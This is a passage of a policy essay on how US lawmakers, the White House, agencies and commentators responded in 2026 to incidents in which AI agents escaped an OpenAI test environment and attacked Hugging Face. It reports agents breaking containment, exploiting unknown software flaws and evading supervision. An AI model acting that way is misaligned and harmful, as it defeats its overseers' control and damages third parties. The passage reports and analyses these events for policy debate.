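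In September, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", but on the 29th he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called these promises "morally binding", and the accord set no penalty for breaking them.

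A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the next day. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly. MeriTalk reports that he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that he opposed exempting the companies from competition law. Two other Republicans stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents now act so fast that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

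*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further steps the administration took that month. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Axios had reported in September that the commission's inquiry began before OpenAI admitted to the July attack.

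On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies advised companies to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to keep monitoring systems where agents can't reach them. The advice was sensible and addressed what had gone wrong, but companies may ignore it.

Anthropic circulated its own draft law. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, and the government could ask a court to block a model. The court could do so only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Nothing the agents are known to have done in 2026 came close to causing that much harm, so the government would have had to show that much worse was about to happen. The draft would also have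 overridden some state laws. Safety campaigners objected that it was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

### A channel to Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, and the Chatham House paper had recommended something similar.

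Trump rejected wider cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This position is coherent if the main danger is that China will catch up, but poor if the main danger is losing control of AI, since an accident in either country could harm both. Aligned interests were the most obviously missing of the five conditions proposed for a treaty after a shock.

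### A warning heeded, an empty promise or hype

Carson thought Congress should act "while these incidents are still warnings". Some people seem to have taken them that way. A source told Axios that the break-in had begun a broader change in how the AI companies thought about developing larger models safely. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents for Congress.

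Others thought the warning had been met with promises that nobody could enforce. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the September hearing that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". The piece in Common Dreams called self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation" and proposed requiring companies to get a federal licence before selling shares.

Voluntary rules sometimes have force. After Three Mile Island, American power companies created a body to inspect their nuclear plants, and an insurer acts on its ratings. The White House accord also provides for inspections, but no insurer or regulator has to act on the results. Hawley's proposal might change that, because a company that had to pay for damage caused by its agents would want insurance, and an insurer would want to know how the company tests them.

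Klonick disputes that the break-in mainly showed how dangerous AI has become. OpenAI had turned off its own safeguards and set up its test badly, and no outsider was checking. She argues that OpenAI described its failure as evidence of its models' extraordinary abilities, so its apology also served as an advertisement while it was preparing to sell shares. Legislators who accept this description propose a kill switch to stop an overpowering machine. Klonick would require incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards, and liability for harm to others. She also warns that bad rules are hard to remove, citing the cookie notices on websites.

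Other commentators agreed with much of this. Dan Guido, a security specialist, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report in *AI Governance* that David Hoffman, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Duke University, saw a failure of governance and also wanted outside oversight of testing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that companies should regularly tell outsiders what models they are using internally. She pointed out that bank regulators place permanent teams of examiners inside large banks.

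I think Klonick is right about the remedies but only partly right about the cause. She writes that the models "escaped because someone left the door open," but in July the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, and they found more during the September pause, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. A careless company becomes more dangerous as its models become more capable, so people who worry about either carelessness or capability have reason to support the same audits and reports. The Kill Switch Act itself includes some of the reporting that Klonick wants.

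In the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that attempts to control AI are futile, because they would have to be global and the companies have enough money to weaken even national rules. He wants governments to concentrate on defence. Even if he is right, a pause could help by giving defenders more time to repair their software before other developers have equally capable models.

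Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was delighted at first. He thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" Participants in the near-miss experiments also tended to admire the outcome instead of worrying about how close it came to disaster. By early August, however, Delangue wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, though he did not endorse the kill switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

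Trump's view changed less. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that he sees AI as vital to the stock market and to competition with China, and that he was still "100% in favor" of superintelligence after the midterm elections.

### Voters and the next Congress

In September 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll described in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. But most of the public already favoured regulation before the incidents. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, more than a year before the break-in, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety even if they slowed development. The questions in these polls differ too much to show whether the incidents changed many minds.

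Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters, including 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans, said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the poll did not separate AI from data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Some people may therefore have voted against data centres because of electricity prices without having heard of Hugging Face.

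Democrats' new majorities in Congress are large, but they can't override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, four more than Democrats have.

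Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Lori Trahan is rewriting the main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting and to let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. There are many proposals, as Kingdon's model requires, but none has a majority yet.

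The AI measure with the best chance of passing in the last weeks of the old Congress was a limit on chip exports. A scandal over sales to China by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had given legislators of both parties a reason to attach the limit to the annual defence bill. It might affect who builds the most advanced models, but it would not keep American companies' agents inside their test environments.

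It is too early to say that Congress has ignored the incidents. It passed its law on oil spills 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and its main banking reform 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Fewer than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Clayton's assessment is due around the beginning of February. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours, and they will soon be able to issue subpoenas. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* warns that comprehensive legislation may still not pass "absent a major AI incident", so the lawyers who wrote it evidently do not count the events of 2026 as one.
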